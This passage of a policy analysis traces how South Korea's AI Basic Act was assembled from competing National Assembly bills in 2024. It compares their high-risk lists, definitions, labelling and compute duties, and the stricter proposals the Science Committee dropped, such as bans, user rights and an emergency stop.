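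Cho was also acting for his constituency in Gwangju, a south-western city that had invested 426.5 billion won in an AI industrial cluster since 2020. The Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry* reports that he wanted the law to establish Gwangju as the country's representative AI city. His bill provided for AI clusters, demonstration projects and, according to the newspaper's December article, an agency to help integrate AI with other industries. He had 19 co-sponsors, including Min, who then introduced his own AI bill.

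Kim Seong-won's bill followed the same model with fewer provisions. Its high-risk list left out transport and decisions by public bodies, and the four groups do not list it among the bills that contain Jung's trust duties. It had no labelling rule for generative AI, but it did include the permit-first principle, which the ministry had removed from the 2023 text.

The three bills of mid-November also appear to belong on the promotional side. Shin & Kim's bulletin describes all three as meant to build a basis for innovation, global competitiveness and the growth of the AI industry. But such summaries usually repeat what sponsors say about their bills, and a bill with that purpose could still contain duties for companies. The title of Choi Min-hee's bill, for example, also refers to trust.

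### Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee

Two opposition members departed from the common model by writing "high-risk AI" in their bills, where the other nine had "high-risk-area AI". The four groups preferred the shorter term because, they argued, not everything used in a sensitive field is dangerous. A program that books hospital appointments and one that recommends cancer treatment both operate in health care, but only the second is likely to do serious harm. The final Act addresses this by requiring a potentially serious effect as well as use in a listed field.

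Kwon's bill was the only one of the 11 to ban any AI, but it left the government to decide by decree which kinds to ban and which to treat as high-risk. The government could then have updated the lists as the technology changed without returning to the Assembly, but a government that preferred light regulation could also have kept them very short. The four groups welcomed the idea of a ban but wanted the statute to name both the banned and the high-risk types.

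Hwang Hee started from a different predecessor, Yoon Young-chan's bill of November 2021. His seven categories of high-risk AI match Yoon's item for item, as they stood before the 2023 merger narrowed them. His bill's title and approach also resemble those of the AI liability bill of February 2023. Hwang gave separate duties to developers and to the companies using their systems. The bill required developers to assess risks to life and safety, keep records that let others trace how they built the system, and strengthen its cybersecurity. It required companies using the system to monitor it continuously and tell users that it was high-risk AI. It was also the only bill of the 11 to give individual users rights against these companies.

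### What the high-risk lists covered

The table compares the 11 bills on the points where their definitions and institutions differed most. "Common list" means the fields in Jung's bill, with small differences in wording.

| Sponsor | High-risk list | Terms for companies | Generative or general-purpose AI | National committee under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung | Common list | One term | Labels; safety duty above a compute threshold | President |
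| Ahn | Common list, plus all biometric processing | Developer and user company | Labels | President |
| Cho In-cheol | Common list, narrower on biometrics | One term | – | President |
| Kim Seong-won | Common list without transport or public decisions, narrower on biometrics | One term | – | Prime minister |
| Min | Common list | One term | Labels | Prime minister |
| Han | Common list | One term | Labels | Prime minister |
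| Bae | Common list | One term | Labels | Prime minister |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Common list | One term | Labels | President |
| Kim Woo-young | Common list | Provider and operator | Reports on high-risk general-purpose models | President |
| Kwon | Left to decree | Developer and user company | – | Prime minister |
| Hwang Hee | Seven categories from 2021 | Developer and user company | – | None |

The biggest practical difference between the bills was in biometrics. Ahn's and Hwang's bills covered biometrics generally, while most of the others covered it only in investigations and arrests. Cho's and Kim Seong-won's bills limited this further, to biometric data held by government bodies. Under that wording, police who searched a private company's collection of faces would apparently not have been using high-risk AI.

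Most items on the common list referred to an existing statute, such as the Medical Devices Act or the Traffic Safety Act, so a company could look up whether its product was covered. Hwang's first category, "AI related to human life", is much broader and much harder to apply. The common list still left room for doubt, and many of the bills let a company ask the science minister whether its AI was high-risk. According to Chambers, some made this confirmation compulsory.

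The four groups considered the lists too short. Among the fields they found missing were:

- machinery and consumer products that need safety checks
- emotion recognition
- assessment in education and job training
- court rulings and administrative decisions
- elections
- military and intelligence work

They supported their case with an accident in November 2023, in which an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed him to death. The accident illustrates the gap well because none of the statutory lists named industrial machinery. They also cited a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre staff after introducing an AI service, a kind of harm that a longer high-risk list would not have prevented.

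One of the missing fields, the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school, does appear in the Act's list, in CSET's translation. Since the groups found no such item in the 11 bills, it must have come from one of the eight later bills or from the committee.

### Who was an operator, and who was a user

Nearly all the bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. The four groups objected that this would include ordinary software, such as the translation programs that existed long before neural networks. They wanted a definition compatible with the OECD's, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Their objection mattered less for the duties in the bills, because most of these applied only to high-risk or generative AI. A program that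 rejects job applicants by simple fixed rules can also treat them unfairly, and the broader definition was more likely to cover it.

The definitions of the people and companies involved caused more trouble. Jung's bill called anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry an "AI business operator", and anyone who receives an AI product or service a "user". The groups applied these terms to the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. The hospital is a user because it receives an AI product, but it may also be an operator because it provides a service with that product. The patient may never use the system. A law that protects "users" could therefore protect the hospital but not the patient, whose health is at stake.

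The same problem arises when a welfare office uses AI to decide who qualifies for benefits, or when police use it to profile a suspect who doesn't know about it. The people with the most to lose in these cases were later called "affected persons". None of the 11 bills clearly treated them as a separate group, and even the rights in Hwang's bill belonged to "users".

Ahn, Kwon and Hwang solved half of the problem by separating companies that develop AI from companies that use it in products or services. The final Act makes a similar division. Kim Woo-young's definitions were more precise. A "provider" develops and supplies an AI product or service, and an "operator" runs an AI system for its own work or to serve others. The four groups endorsed both definitions. Under them, the hospital would clearly have been an operator, and so would a welfare office, even though it isn't a business. But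 Kim kept the usual definition of a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, so a hospital could still have been a user as well as an operator.

### Generative and general-purpose AI

Six of the 11 bills required companies to label what generative AI produces. The four groups thought that a labelling rule missed the larger issue, and wanted duties for general-purpose AI, meaning models that companies can adapt to many tasks. The model behind a chatbot can also rank job applicants or predict which borrowers will default, and those uses may produce no text or image to label.

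Only Kim Woo-young's bill defined such models. It would have required companies responsible for high-risk ones to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity, but it did not require labels. Jung's bill required labels and safety measures, but only for generative AI. The groups wanted the committee to combine the two approaches. Jung's bill would have required companies to reduce the risks they found, and Kim's would have given the government more information about how companies had built and tested their models.

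### The national committee

Ten of the 11 bills created a national AI committee to decide on plans and policies. Five put it under the president and five under the prime minister. Hwang's bill instead proposed a committee to mediate disputes over AI. The choice between president and prime minister mattered much less after 26 September, when the government launched a committee chaired by the president before any law required one. The bills could then give that committee a statutory basis.

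The groups were more concerned about who would run the system day to day. Under all 11 bills, the science ministry would be in charge, whoever chaired the committee, and the groups argued that the ministry was too committed to promoting the industry to supervise it. Like the Human Rights Commission in 2023, they wanted an independent authority. They also objected to a statutory association for promoting AI that Ahn, Cho and Kim Seong-won proposed, because they expected it to lobby for companies with public support.

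### Promotion, safety and the two parties

Of the 11 bills in the October comparison, four came from the ruling conservatives, usually seen as the party of business, and seven from the opposition. Only a few of the differences between them fit the expectation that the ruling party would stress promotion and the opposition safety. The ban on some kinds of AI, the rights for users and the impact assessment all came from opposition members. So did the provisions in the bills of Cho, Han and Kim Woo-young that let the minister recommend that companies comply with their duties. The lightest bill, Kim Seong-won's, came from the ruling party.

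The pattern disappears or reverses on other points. Only ruling-party bills included a safety institute (two bills) or safety duties based on training compute (one bill). Three of the four ruling-party bills required labels for generative AI, compared with three of the seven opposition bills. One bill from each side included the permit-first principle. Both sides were split over whether the committee should be the president's or the prime minister's, with two ruling-party and three opposition bills for each option. The three bills presented in mid-November as promoting the industry all came from the opposition.

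The opposition's bills differed more from one another than the typical opposition bill did from Jung's. Kwon and Hwang wrote the strictest bills, but nothing in the other opposition bills suggests that the Democratic Party had adopted their approach. Five bills for which only the sponsors are known could change these conclusions somewhat, though two of them were joint bills and only two came from the opposition alone.

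The parties were also close on penalties. Most of the 11 bills set a penalty for leaking official secrets. Bae's and Lee Hoon-ki's bills also set one for misusing the name of an AI policy centre, and Kwon's set one for breaching the ban it contained. None set a penalty for companies that neglected their duties over high-risk AI. According to the four groups, the science ministry held that penalties needed a social consensus first, and the groups asked why the rest of the law did not need one too.

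## How the committee turned 19 bills into one text

On 24 September 2024, the Science Committee heard from experts at a public hearing on AI and digital inclusion. The Korea Times counted ten AI bills in the Assembly at the time. If that count was complete, members introduced nine of the 19 bills after the hearing.

Bae Kyung-hoon of LG wanted the Assembly to pass a minimal set of standards first and amend them as public debate went on. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who publishes in English as Kyoungjin Choi, asked for a law limited to the most fundamental principles common to all sectors, with specific rules for each sector. Medical law could then govern diagnostic systems and financial law could govern loan scoring, while the AI law set the principles they shared. Many other participants also favoured a short law. Companies had reason to want at least a short law,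 because several ministries were pursuing their own AI policies and no common guidelines existed.

Yoo Seung-ik, a deputy director at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, asked for effective enforcement measures. His request was a criticism of the pending bills, which set no penalty for companies that neglected their high-risk duties. It was compatible with Bae's and Choi's requests, because a short law can also include penalties.

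Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun answered questions for the science ministry. Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who chaired the committee, urged members to combine the bills into one. According to Chang and colleagues, civil society groups had asked the Assembly to set up a special AI committee that would work across the standing committees, because AI affects the whole of society. The bills stayed with the Science Committee, which works mainly with the ministry that promotes the AI industry.

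### From the party deal to the committee vote

On 13 November, the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the AI Basic Act outside the committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, which does not give the terms. On the afternoon of 21 November, the review subcommittee approved a text that merged the 19 bills. The regulatory news service MLex called it a "unified draft" in *South Korea key parliamentary panel adopts unified AI framework law draft*.

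Chang and colleagues count two subcommittee meetings on the bills. The meeting of 21 November must have been the second, since it ended in approval, but they do not date the first. They cite the subcommittee's minutes for the 2023 merger but not the 2024 one, and neither they nor the newspaper describes any exchange between members over a particular clause. Most of the reasons for the committee's changes therefore have to be inferred by comparing the texts or taken from what people said outside the meetings.

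The subcommittee also voted that afternoon to abolish the law limiting mobile phone subsidies and approved replacement rules for phone sales. Ruling-party members objected to the new rules, and one of them, Park Chung-kwon, complained that a request to abolish regulation had led to stronger regulation. The Asia Business Daily reported no similar dispute over the AI text. That suggests the parties had few disagreements left about AI, although a short news report could easily have missed one over wording.

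Cho In-cheol announced on 25 November that the merged text included key provisions of his bill and gave his city, Gwangju, a legal basis as an "AI hub", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joincheol Jo*. The full Science Committee approved the text the next day, unanimously according to both Yulchon and Yoo (2024) in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*.

Outsiders still knew little about what the committee had approved. Yoo, a specialist reporter for MLex, wrote that day that details had not been disclosed and that high-performance foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, would probably fall outside the law. His prediction was at best half right, and he had almost certainly not seen the text, which contained a safety duty for AI trained with large amounts of computing power.

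The plenary was expected to vote on 28 November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*. That would have been a week after the subcommittee first approved the merged text, but the vote took place on 26 December.

### Two definitions of AI

Most of the bills defined AI by the human abilities it imitates. Four civil society groups compared 11 of them in October and wanted the OECD's definition instead, which is based on whether a system infers its outputs from its input. The groups pointed out that the European Union, the US executive order on AI and the Council of Europe's AI convention all used the OECD's concept.

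The committee kept the bills' definition of "artificial intelligence" and added a separate definition of an "AI system" modelled on the OECD's, as CSET's translation of the Act shows. Chang and colleagues list the adoption of the OECD's definition among the improvements on the ruling party's bill.

The second definition matters more to companies. In Shin & Kim's summary, high-impact AI and generative AI are both kinds of AI system, so a product has to meet the OECD-style test before the duties for either category apply. That requirement helps a company whose ordinary translation software makes no inferences, but it could also exempt a program that rejects job applicants by fixed rules.

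### Operators, users and affected persons

The final text divides AI business operators into developers, who develop and provide AI, and those who offer products or services using AI. English writing on AI law often calls the second kind "deployers". Kwon Chil-seung's bill uses the same Korean names for the two kinds, and the four groups found the same division in the bills of Ahn Cheol-soo and Hwang Hee.

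The wording of the definitions suggests a second source. The Act and Kwon's bill both define a deployer as someone who provides products or services using AI. But Kwon defined a developer as anyone engaged in economic activity related to developing AI. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, which is how Kim Woo-young defined a "provider". The committee may have combined the two bills, or a later bill may already have done so.

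The committee did not use Kim's definition of an "operator", which covered anyone running an AI system "for its own work" or to serve others. This leaves a gap in recruitment, one of the Act's high-impact fields. A company that sells recruitment software is plainly a developer, but an employer who buys the software to screen its own applicants offers them no product or service. Under the Act's definition, the employer therefore appears to be a user, and most of the duties do not apply to users. Kim's definition would have made the employer an operator because it uses the software for its own work.

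The division between developers and deployers also affects only some of the duties. In Shin & Kim's summary, it is deployers who have to notify users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and who are asked to have its effect on basic rights assessed. But the main duties for high-impact AI, in Article 34, fall on both developers and deployers. The four groups had complained that Jung Jeom-sik's bill didn't make clear which company had to carry out these same duties, and the final text addresses this only by naming both.

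The Act does recognise the applicant as an "affected person", a term for people whose lives, safety or rights an AI system affects. Article 3, on basic principles, gives them a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons for an AI system's decision, as far as technically and reasonably feasible. The nearest precedent was in Hwang's bill, which gave only "users" a right to demand an explanation, and only for high-risk AI.

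Chang and colleagues welcome the new term and the explanation clause but criticise the Act for not specifying affected persons' rights and remedies. Article 3 gives a rejected applicant a principle to cite but no procedure for obtaining the explanation. The advance notice in Article 31 and the protection plan in Article 34 are both for users. The Act now recognises that a patient has an interest in the diagnostic system their hospital uses, but the company that built the system may owe its notice to the hospital rather than the patient.

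### High-impact AI

The committee changed "high-risk-area AI", the term in nine of the 11 bills, to "high-impact AI". It is unclear who proposed the change or why. The Asia Business Daily said the new term covers technology that poses risks such as leaks of personal information, but this matches neither the definition nor the list of fields. Chang and colleagues put "high-risk" in brackets after the new term.

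The committee met part of the four groups' objection to the old term by dropping the word "area". But the groups wanted "high-risk AI", and the committee also removed "risk" from the name. Companies would presumably rather tell customers that a product is high-impact than high-risk. That is a plausible motive for the change, though nobody on either side is quoted as giving it.

The word "impact" in the new term was already in Jung's list, which ended with a general item for other AI that has a "serious effect" on safety, health or basic rights. "Effect" and "impact" translate the same Korean word. The committee also kept the word "risk" in the definition, which, according to Shin & Kim's summary, covers systems that may endanger life, safety or basic rights as well as those that may seriously affect them.

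The committee kept much of the old text in the list. In CSET's translation, nine of the ten named fields correspond to the eight in Jung's bill, with energy and drinking water as separate items. The entry on medical devices now includes digital ones, which only Ahn's bill, of the 11, had included. The committee left his broader treatment of biometrics out of the list, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is no more clearly covered than it was in 2023.

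The tenth field, the assessment of school pupils, is the only entirely new one. The four groups had asked for a field on education and job training that would cover assessment, access to opportunities, resource allocation and cheating detection. The committee, or the sponsor of a later bill, adopted only a small part of this and left out universities and vocational courses. Chang and colleagues describe elsewhere in their report how the Ministry of Education was preparing to introduce AI digital textbooks in 2025 against opposition from teachers and parents. That dispute may explain why the list includes schools but not elections, emotion recognition or court decisions, though Chang and colleagues do not make this connection.

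The duties in Article 34 changed even less. All six items of Jung's Article 28 appear in Shin & Kim's summary of the final article, including the open-ended one that lets the national committee add measures. Seven other bills had similar duties, so the committee had an easy majority for keeping them. Article 35, which has a narrower origin, calls for deployers to make an effort to have the effects of high-impact AI assessed, as Lee Hoon-ki's bill did. It also directs state bodies to give priority to assessed products when they buy AI, which gives companies that hope to sell to the government a commercial reason to comply with an otherwise nearly voluntary duty.

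### Labels for generative AI

Besides requiring advance notice to users and labels on AI-generated output, Article 31 addresses deepfakes. If AI business operators use an AI system to provide artificial output that people could easily mistake for reality, they must make clear to users that it is artificial.

Six of the 11 bills, three from each side, already had provisions on notice and labelling, so the merged text was always likely to include a labelling duty. The origin of the deepfake duty is less clear. Chang and colleagues say the final text strengthened the transparency rules in the ruling party's bill, and they mention deepfakes, but they do not identify who proposed the addition. Civic groups had raised the misuse of AI for deepfakes around the time of the September hearing.

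### The safety duty for the largest systems

Article 32 comes from Jung's bill, the only one of the 11 with a safety duty tied to training compute. In his bill, the duty applied only to generative AI. The final article covers any AI system trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree, so it could also apply to a very large model that predicts or classifies but does not generate text or images.

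That change partly met the four groups' October request to extend Jung's safety duty to general-purpose AI and combine it with the reporting rules in Kim Woo-young's bill. Article 32 requires operators to submit the results of their safety work to the science minister, which resembles Kim's requirement to report safety tests. It does not require them to disclose their training data, the part of Kim's bill that the groups cared about most because it affects copyright and privacy.

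### The governing bodies

The bills had split evenly over whether to put the national AI committee under the president or the prime minister. The final text put it under the president, as the government had already done when it launched its own committee two days after the hearing. Under Article 7, most of the committee's members come from outside the government, which Shin & Kim describe as a way to let the private sector lead. The committee decides on the three-year plan and on matters of high-impact AI regulation, and it can add to the measures that Article 34 requires of companies.

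Ahn's and Jung's bills, from the ruling party's side, proposed the AI Safety Institute in Article 12, but the four groups also supported it. Article 12 allows the minister to operate the institute but does not require it.

The law also kept less prominent bodies from the bills. The AI Policy Center in Article 11 has the name used in Bae Jun-young's and Lee Hoon-ki's bills, while seven other bills had proposed a "national AI centre". Article 26 gives a legal basis to an AI promotion association, as the bills of Ahn, Cho and Kim Seong-won did, although the four groups had warned that it would act as a lobby. The groups had the same worry about the private self-regulatory committees in eight of the bills. Article 28 keeps these committees but calls them ethics committees.

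### The clauses and their nearest sources

The table lists the main clauses with the bills that contained something similar. The matches are based on the four groups' comparison of 11 bills, and the article numbers come from Shin & Kim and the English text issued under the Ministry of Science and ICT's name.

| Clause | Nearest source among the 11 bills | Article |
|---|---|---|
| OECD-style definition of an AI system | None identified | 2 |
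| High-impact fields | Jung's list, shared by seven other bills with small differences | 2 |
| Digital medical devices | Ahn | 2 |
| Pupil assessment | None | 2 |
| Developers and deployers | Ahn, Kwon, Hwang; part of the wording as in Kim Woo-young | 2 |
| Affected persons | None; Hwang gave users a right to an explanation | 2, 3 |
| National committee under the president | Ahn, Jung, Cho, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young | 7 |
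| AI Policy Center | Bae, Lee Hoon-ki | 11 |
| AI Safety Institute | Ahn, Jung | 12 |
| AI clusters | Cho, possibly others | 23 |
| Promotion association | Ahn, Cho, Kim Seong-won | 26 |
| Private ethics committees | Eight bills, as self-regulatory committees | 28 |
| Support for voluntary certification | Most bills, but not Hwang's | 30 |
| Notice and labels for generative AI | Ahn, Jung, Min, Han, Bae, Lee Hoon-ki | 31 |
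| Safety duty above a compute threshold | Jung, for generative AI only | 32 |
| Duties for high-impact AI | Jung and seven others | 34 |
| Effort to assess impact | Lee Hoon-ki | 35 |

A match in the table shows that an idea was available to the committee, but does not prove that the committee took it from that bill. A larger problem is that any of the eight November bills could be the source of a clause marked "none", and their sponsors had time to read the four groups' paper before writing them. The comparison also omits some subjects, such as the duty of foreign companies to appoint an agent in South Korea (Article 36), so it cannot show whether any of the 11 bills included this duty.

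### Were two meetings enough?

Chang and colleagues object that the committee approved an entirely new framework law after only two subcommittee meetings and without enough public discussion. One could reply that the arguments were old, since members had been introducing AI bills since July 2020 and the same committee's subcommittee had already merged seven of them.

This is a good reply for much of the text. The Human Rights Commission, business groups, law firms and civic groups had all had time to study the high-risk fields and the trust duties, most of which date from February 2023. A third or fourth meeting would probably have covered familiar material. The number of meetings is also a crude measure when party leaders and officials negotiate between meetings. Several of the changes, including the OECD-style definition and the term "affected person", match requests in the paper that the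 four groups published three weeks before the subcommittee's vote, so someone involved in drafting was evidently still open to criticism at that stage.

The reply is much weaker for the provisions that were new in 2024, because they had not been through four years of debate. These were the effect-based definition of high-impact AI, the wider compute duty, the minister's powers of investigation and the exclusion of defence AI. In December a ruling-party member objected that the committee's alternative contained investigation powers missing from the original bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The earlier debate had not taken place mainly in the Assembly either. Chang and colleagues conclude from the minutes that the 2023 subcommittee also hurried past the main issues, and the Assembly did not publish the approved text.

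Publicizing the merged draft would have helped more than holding extra meetings. The committee voted five days after the subcommittee, on a text whose details were still undisclosed, and the procedure gave the public no comment period on a committee alternative. Outside readers quickly find faults in definitions. The four groups had spotted the confusion between a hospital and its patients in the original bills, and could have asked the same question about an employer and its job applicants. The committee had finished its work by the time they submitted their own draft law as a petition on 3 December.

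## Stricter proposals that were dropped

Most of the duties the Science Committee kept had appeared in several bills, while the stricter proposals had one sponsor each. Among the 11 bills of October 2024, only Kwon Chil-seung's banned any AI, only Hwang Hee's gave individuals rights against companies, only Lee Hoon-ki's provided for impact assessment, only Cho In-cheol's required an emergency stop, and only Kim Woo-young's set duties for general-purpose models. All five sponsors were Democrats. None of the 11 bills created an independent regulator or made companies publish what they used to train their systems.

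A proposal sometimes became law even though only one bill contained it. Jung Jeom-sik's bill was the only one of the 11 with a safety duty for AI trained above a compute threshold, and that duty became Article 32. But Chang and colleagues call his bill effectively the government's own and report that every member of the People Power Party signed it. The ministry did not want to go much further than that bill. According to the four civil society groups that compared the bills, the ministry's position was that South Korea was only beginning to adopt AI and should keep regulation to a minimum.

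The groups replied that the state did not need a new law to promote AI. The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization already allowed it to do so, and the ministry had drawn up a budget of about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. They argued that the country lacked rules on risk. This argument about the purpose of an AI law is persuasive, but it doesn't show that any particular clause was well drafted, and some of the stricter ones were not.

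### Banned AI

Article 21 of Kwon's bill banned the development and use of AI that seriously violates or threatens human dignity or human peace and safety, according to the law firm Lee & Ko. The bill set a penalty for breaching the ban but left a decree to specify which types of AI were banned, so companies would have faced punishment under a rule whose content the Assembly had never voted on.

Kwon was much more specific about the exceptions. Once the national AI committee had deliberated on a case, people could still develop and use banned AI in order to:

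- search for crime victims and missing children
- prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- respond to requests from investigating authorities
- catch criminals

The first two closely resemble exceptions to the EU AI Act's ban on live biometric identification by police in public places, so Kwon may have had that technology in mind. But the exceptions in his bill covered every kind of banned AI. If the government had banned a system that scores citizens on their behaviour, it could still have been used at an investigator's request.

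The four groups wanted the statute to name each banned type of AI, with narrow exceptions, as the EU does. They cited practices the EU prohibits, including social scoring, predictive policing, and face databases scraped from the internet, like that of the US company Clearview AI. A company that breaks the EU's bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

According to Chang and colleagues, the government opposed any ban, arguing that no country outside the European Union had banned types of AI and that bans could hold back the industry. The first argument proves little, because the only comparable law at the time, the EU's, did contain bans. Shin & Kim noted in December 2024 that South Korea would be the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to have a general AI law.

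A ban on social scoring would have affected South Korea's large AI developers little, if at all, but a ban on predictive policing might have affected the state itself. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital-rights group Jinbonet, wrote for APC that the police had reportedly finished developing and testing camera systems meant to identify and track people and to predict crime. The government therefore had its own interest in whether predictive policing was banned, although nobody is on record as opposing the ban for that reason.

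Some also thought a ban was premature while the technology was young. The four groups answered that companies resist a ban more strongly once they have built the product, and that letting firms invest in something the state may later outlaw does not help the industry. This is a good argument for a list written into the statute but a poor one for Kwon's version, because a company reading Article 21 could not have known what to avoid until the decree appeared.

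The eight bills outside the October comparison could have contained another ban. Shin & Kim report promotional aims for Choi Min-hee's bill and the two introduced in the same week, which makes a ban in those three unlikely. Chang and colleagues do not mention a second ban, though they would have had strong reason to.

Nothing of Article 21 remains in the Act. The minister can order a company to stop breaching its duties, but a company that meets them may offer any kind of AI that other laws allow.

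### Hwang Hee's rights and mediation committee

According to the four groups, Article 21 of Hwang's bill would have given users of high-risk AI the right to an explanation and the right to object to the product or service or refuse it. Companies would have had to tell users about these rights. Users could also have requested relevant records and, if the company refused, applied for an order to produce them.

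An earlier bill, which lapsed with the 21st Assembly, shows how this was meant to work. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023) is an English translation of it. The earlier bill has the same title as Hwang's 2024 bill, and its developer duties (Article 19) and rights (Article 21) match the four groups' account of his. Hwang very probably reused the text, although some details may have changed.

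Under the 2023 text, a user who suspected that high-risk AI had put them at a disadvantage could ask the company for data to check. If the company refused, the user could turn to the Information and Communications Strategy Committee, an existing government body. The committee could order disclosure, and the company then had seven days to comply.

Under the bill, a company that harmed a user by breaching its duties would have had to pay compensation. It could have escaped or reduced its liability by proving one of five defences, for example that it had not been negligent, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. This put the burden of proof on the company rather than on the person harmed, who usually cannot see how an AI system works and would struggle to prove negligence.

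The bill would have created an AI Dispute Mediation Committee to settle disputes out of court. It would have had up to 20 members, who could include judges or lawyers, academics, industry executives and people recommended by civic or consumer groups. The committee would have had 60 days, extendable, to draft a settlement. Each side would then have had 15 days to accept, with silence counted as a refusal. A settlement that both sides accepted would have had the same force as one made in court. The process would have been useful against a company that cared about its reputation, but a company could have blocked a settlement by not replying.

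Although these rights applied only to "users", the four groups supported them and cited foreign precedents. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and gives those affected by high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. US rules for AI bought by federal agencies provided for human review, appeals and, where possible, opting out.

No one is quoted as arguing specifically against Hwang's rights. The best available argument is that South Korean law already contained some of them. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse or demand an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system made using their personal information, if the decision significantly affects their rights or obligations. 양 also identifies this article as Korean law's protection for individuals against AI decisions. But Hwang's rights would have applied even when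 a human took a real part in the decision, which Article 37-2 does not cover.

The Act keeps explanation as a principle in Article 3 and extends it from users to affected persons. It also lets affected persons report breaches to the ministry. It leaves out the rights Hwang proposed to object, refuse and obtain records, as well as his mediation committee.

### A job applicant under three texts

After the vote, Oh asked in his APC article how job seekers could recognise bias in recruitment AI, which he said public institutions and businesses already used widely. For example, a company might buy software that scores applicants' CVs and automatically rejects those with low scores. An applicant who took two years off to care for a parent might suspect that the software lowered her score because of the gap.

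The table compares what she could do under Hwang's bill (using the 2023 text for details), Jung's bill and the Act.

| | Hwang's bill | Jung's bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover hiring software? | Yes, if a decree names it | Yes | Yes, if the effect may be serious |
| Her legal status | "User" at best | None | Affected person |
| Explanation | A right, if she is a user | The software company must have a plan for explanations | A principle without a procedure |
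| Objection or refusal | A right, if she is a user | No | No |
| Where she can take her case | Mediation committee | Nowhere | She can report a breach to the ministry |
| Special rule on compensation | Yes, if she is a user | No | No |

Under Hwang's bill, her position depends largely on whether she is a user. If she had recorded a video interview on the software company's website, she could argue that she had used its service. If the software only read her CV, the employer is more likely to be the user. The employer might not owe her any duties either, because the bill imposed them on companies that develop high-risk AI or offer products or services with it.

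Two provisions would still have helped her. The 2023 text required developers to explain how their algorithms work to "users and stakeholders", except where trade secrets were involved, and a rejected applicant is plainly a stakeholder. It also opened mediation to anyone with a dispute about AI, so she could have asked the committee for a settlement without first proving she was a user, though the software company could have declined it.

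Jung's bill listed hiring as high-risk and required the software company to have people supervise the system and to prepare explanations of its results. But the bill gave applicants no right to receive those explanations. Any advance notice would have gone to the employer, as the user of the product. The software company would have faced no penalty for failing to comply.

The Act is better for her than Jung's bill because it recognises that the decision affects her and gives her somewhere to complain. If she reports the software company, the ministry can investigate whether it has met its duties for high-impact AI and order it to correct a breach. The company faces a fine only if it disobeys that order. Even a successful complaint might not help her, because the order would concern the company's risk management or record-keeping. The Act does not let the ministry make the employer reconsider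 her.

Her strongest claim comes from outside all three texts, under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. Because nobody at the company reviewed the rejection, that article should let her demand an explanation or refuse the automated decision. An employer could avoid this by having a recruiter make the final decision after seeing the score. She would then have only the AI Basic Act to rely on, even though the score might have determined the outcome just as surely.

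### Impact assessment

An impact assessment identifies whom a system could harm and how the operator can prevent that harm, before the system goes into use. In the hiring example, the company would have tested whether the software penalises career breaks before rejecting anyone.

The Human Rights Commission had recommended such assessments in 2023, and the four groups wanted to make them compulsory at least for companies that use high-risk AI. None of the 11 bills made them compulsory. Lee Hoon-ki's bill asked companies only to try to carry them out, and left their content and method to a decree. The committee therefore did not weaken a compulsory duty when it wrote Article 35.

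The Assembly may have been wary of imposing a duty before anyone had defined an adequate assessment, although the Human Rights Commission had published an assessment tool for AI in May 2024 that the decree could have drawn on. Chang and colleagues accuse the science ministry of ignoring the tool.

The wording also makes the duty hard to enforce. The minister can order a company to correct a breach, but a company that only has to try to carry out an assessment could discuss one at a single meeting, decide against it, and claim to have made an effort.

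### The emergency stop

Article 28 of Cho In-cheol's bill required AI products to have an emergency stop function. This has a clear purpose in a factory robot or a self-driving vehicle, which can injure someone in seconds, but its benefit is much less obvious in a translation app, which the user can just close.

The four groups agreed that such a function was needed but wanted to require it only for high-risk AI, as one of the operator's duties. That would have excluded the translation app. It would also have excluded many factory robots, unless the Assembly had accepted the groups' request to add industrial machinery to the high-risk list. Cho's broader wording covered the robots without that change.

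No objection to the clause or reason for dropping it is on record. Officials may have thought it duplicated existing law. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Chang and colleagues reproduce, lets the science minister set minimum safety measures for intelligent technology, which may include ways to shut a system down from outside in an emergency. But Article 60 doesn't require the minister to act, and Chang and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the ministry appeared not to have announced any such measures. Cho's clause would have put the requirement in the statute.

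The closest provision in the AI Basic Act is the duty to have people oversee high-impact AI. The Act does not explicitly require a stop function, but a court or the ministry could perhaps interpret that duty as requiring one, because a supervisor who cannot stop the system is not much use in an emergency.

### General-purpose models

Kim Woo-young's bill would have required reports on training data, safety tests and cybersecurity for what it called "high-risk general-purpose foundation models". The idea had foreign support in 2024. The four groups noted that the EU's AI Act and the US executive order both required some government oversight and required the most dangerous models to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

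Alongside its strict rules, Kim's bill contained "permit first, regulate later" (Article 14), the principle that the ministry had removed from the 2023 text. He seems to have wanted companies to release AI freely while the government stayed informed about the most powerful models. These aims are compatible, since a government that plans to intervene only after harm has occurred needs to know about the models it may have to regulate.

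Article 32 of the Act keeps only the requirement to report safety work, and applies it to models trained with computing power above a threshold rather than to general-purpose models. A company that trains a model below the threshold has no duty under Article 32, even if it supplies the model to hundreds of other firms and the model's errors spread widely.

### The list of training data

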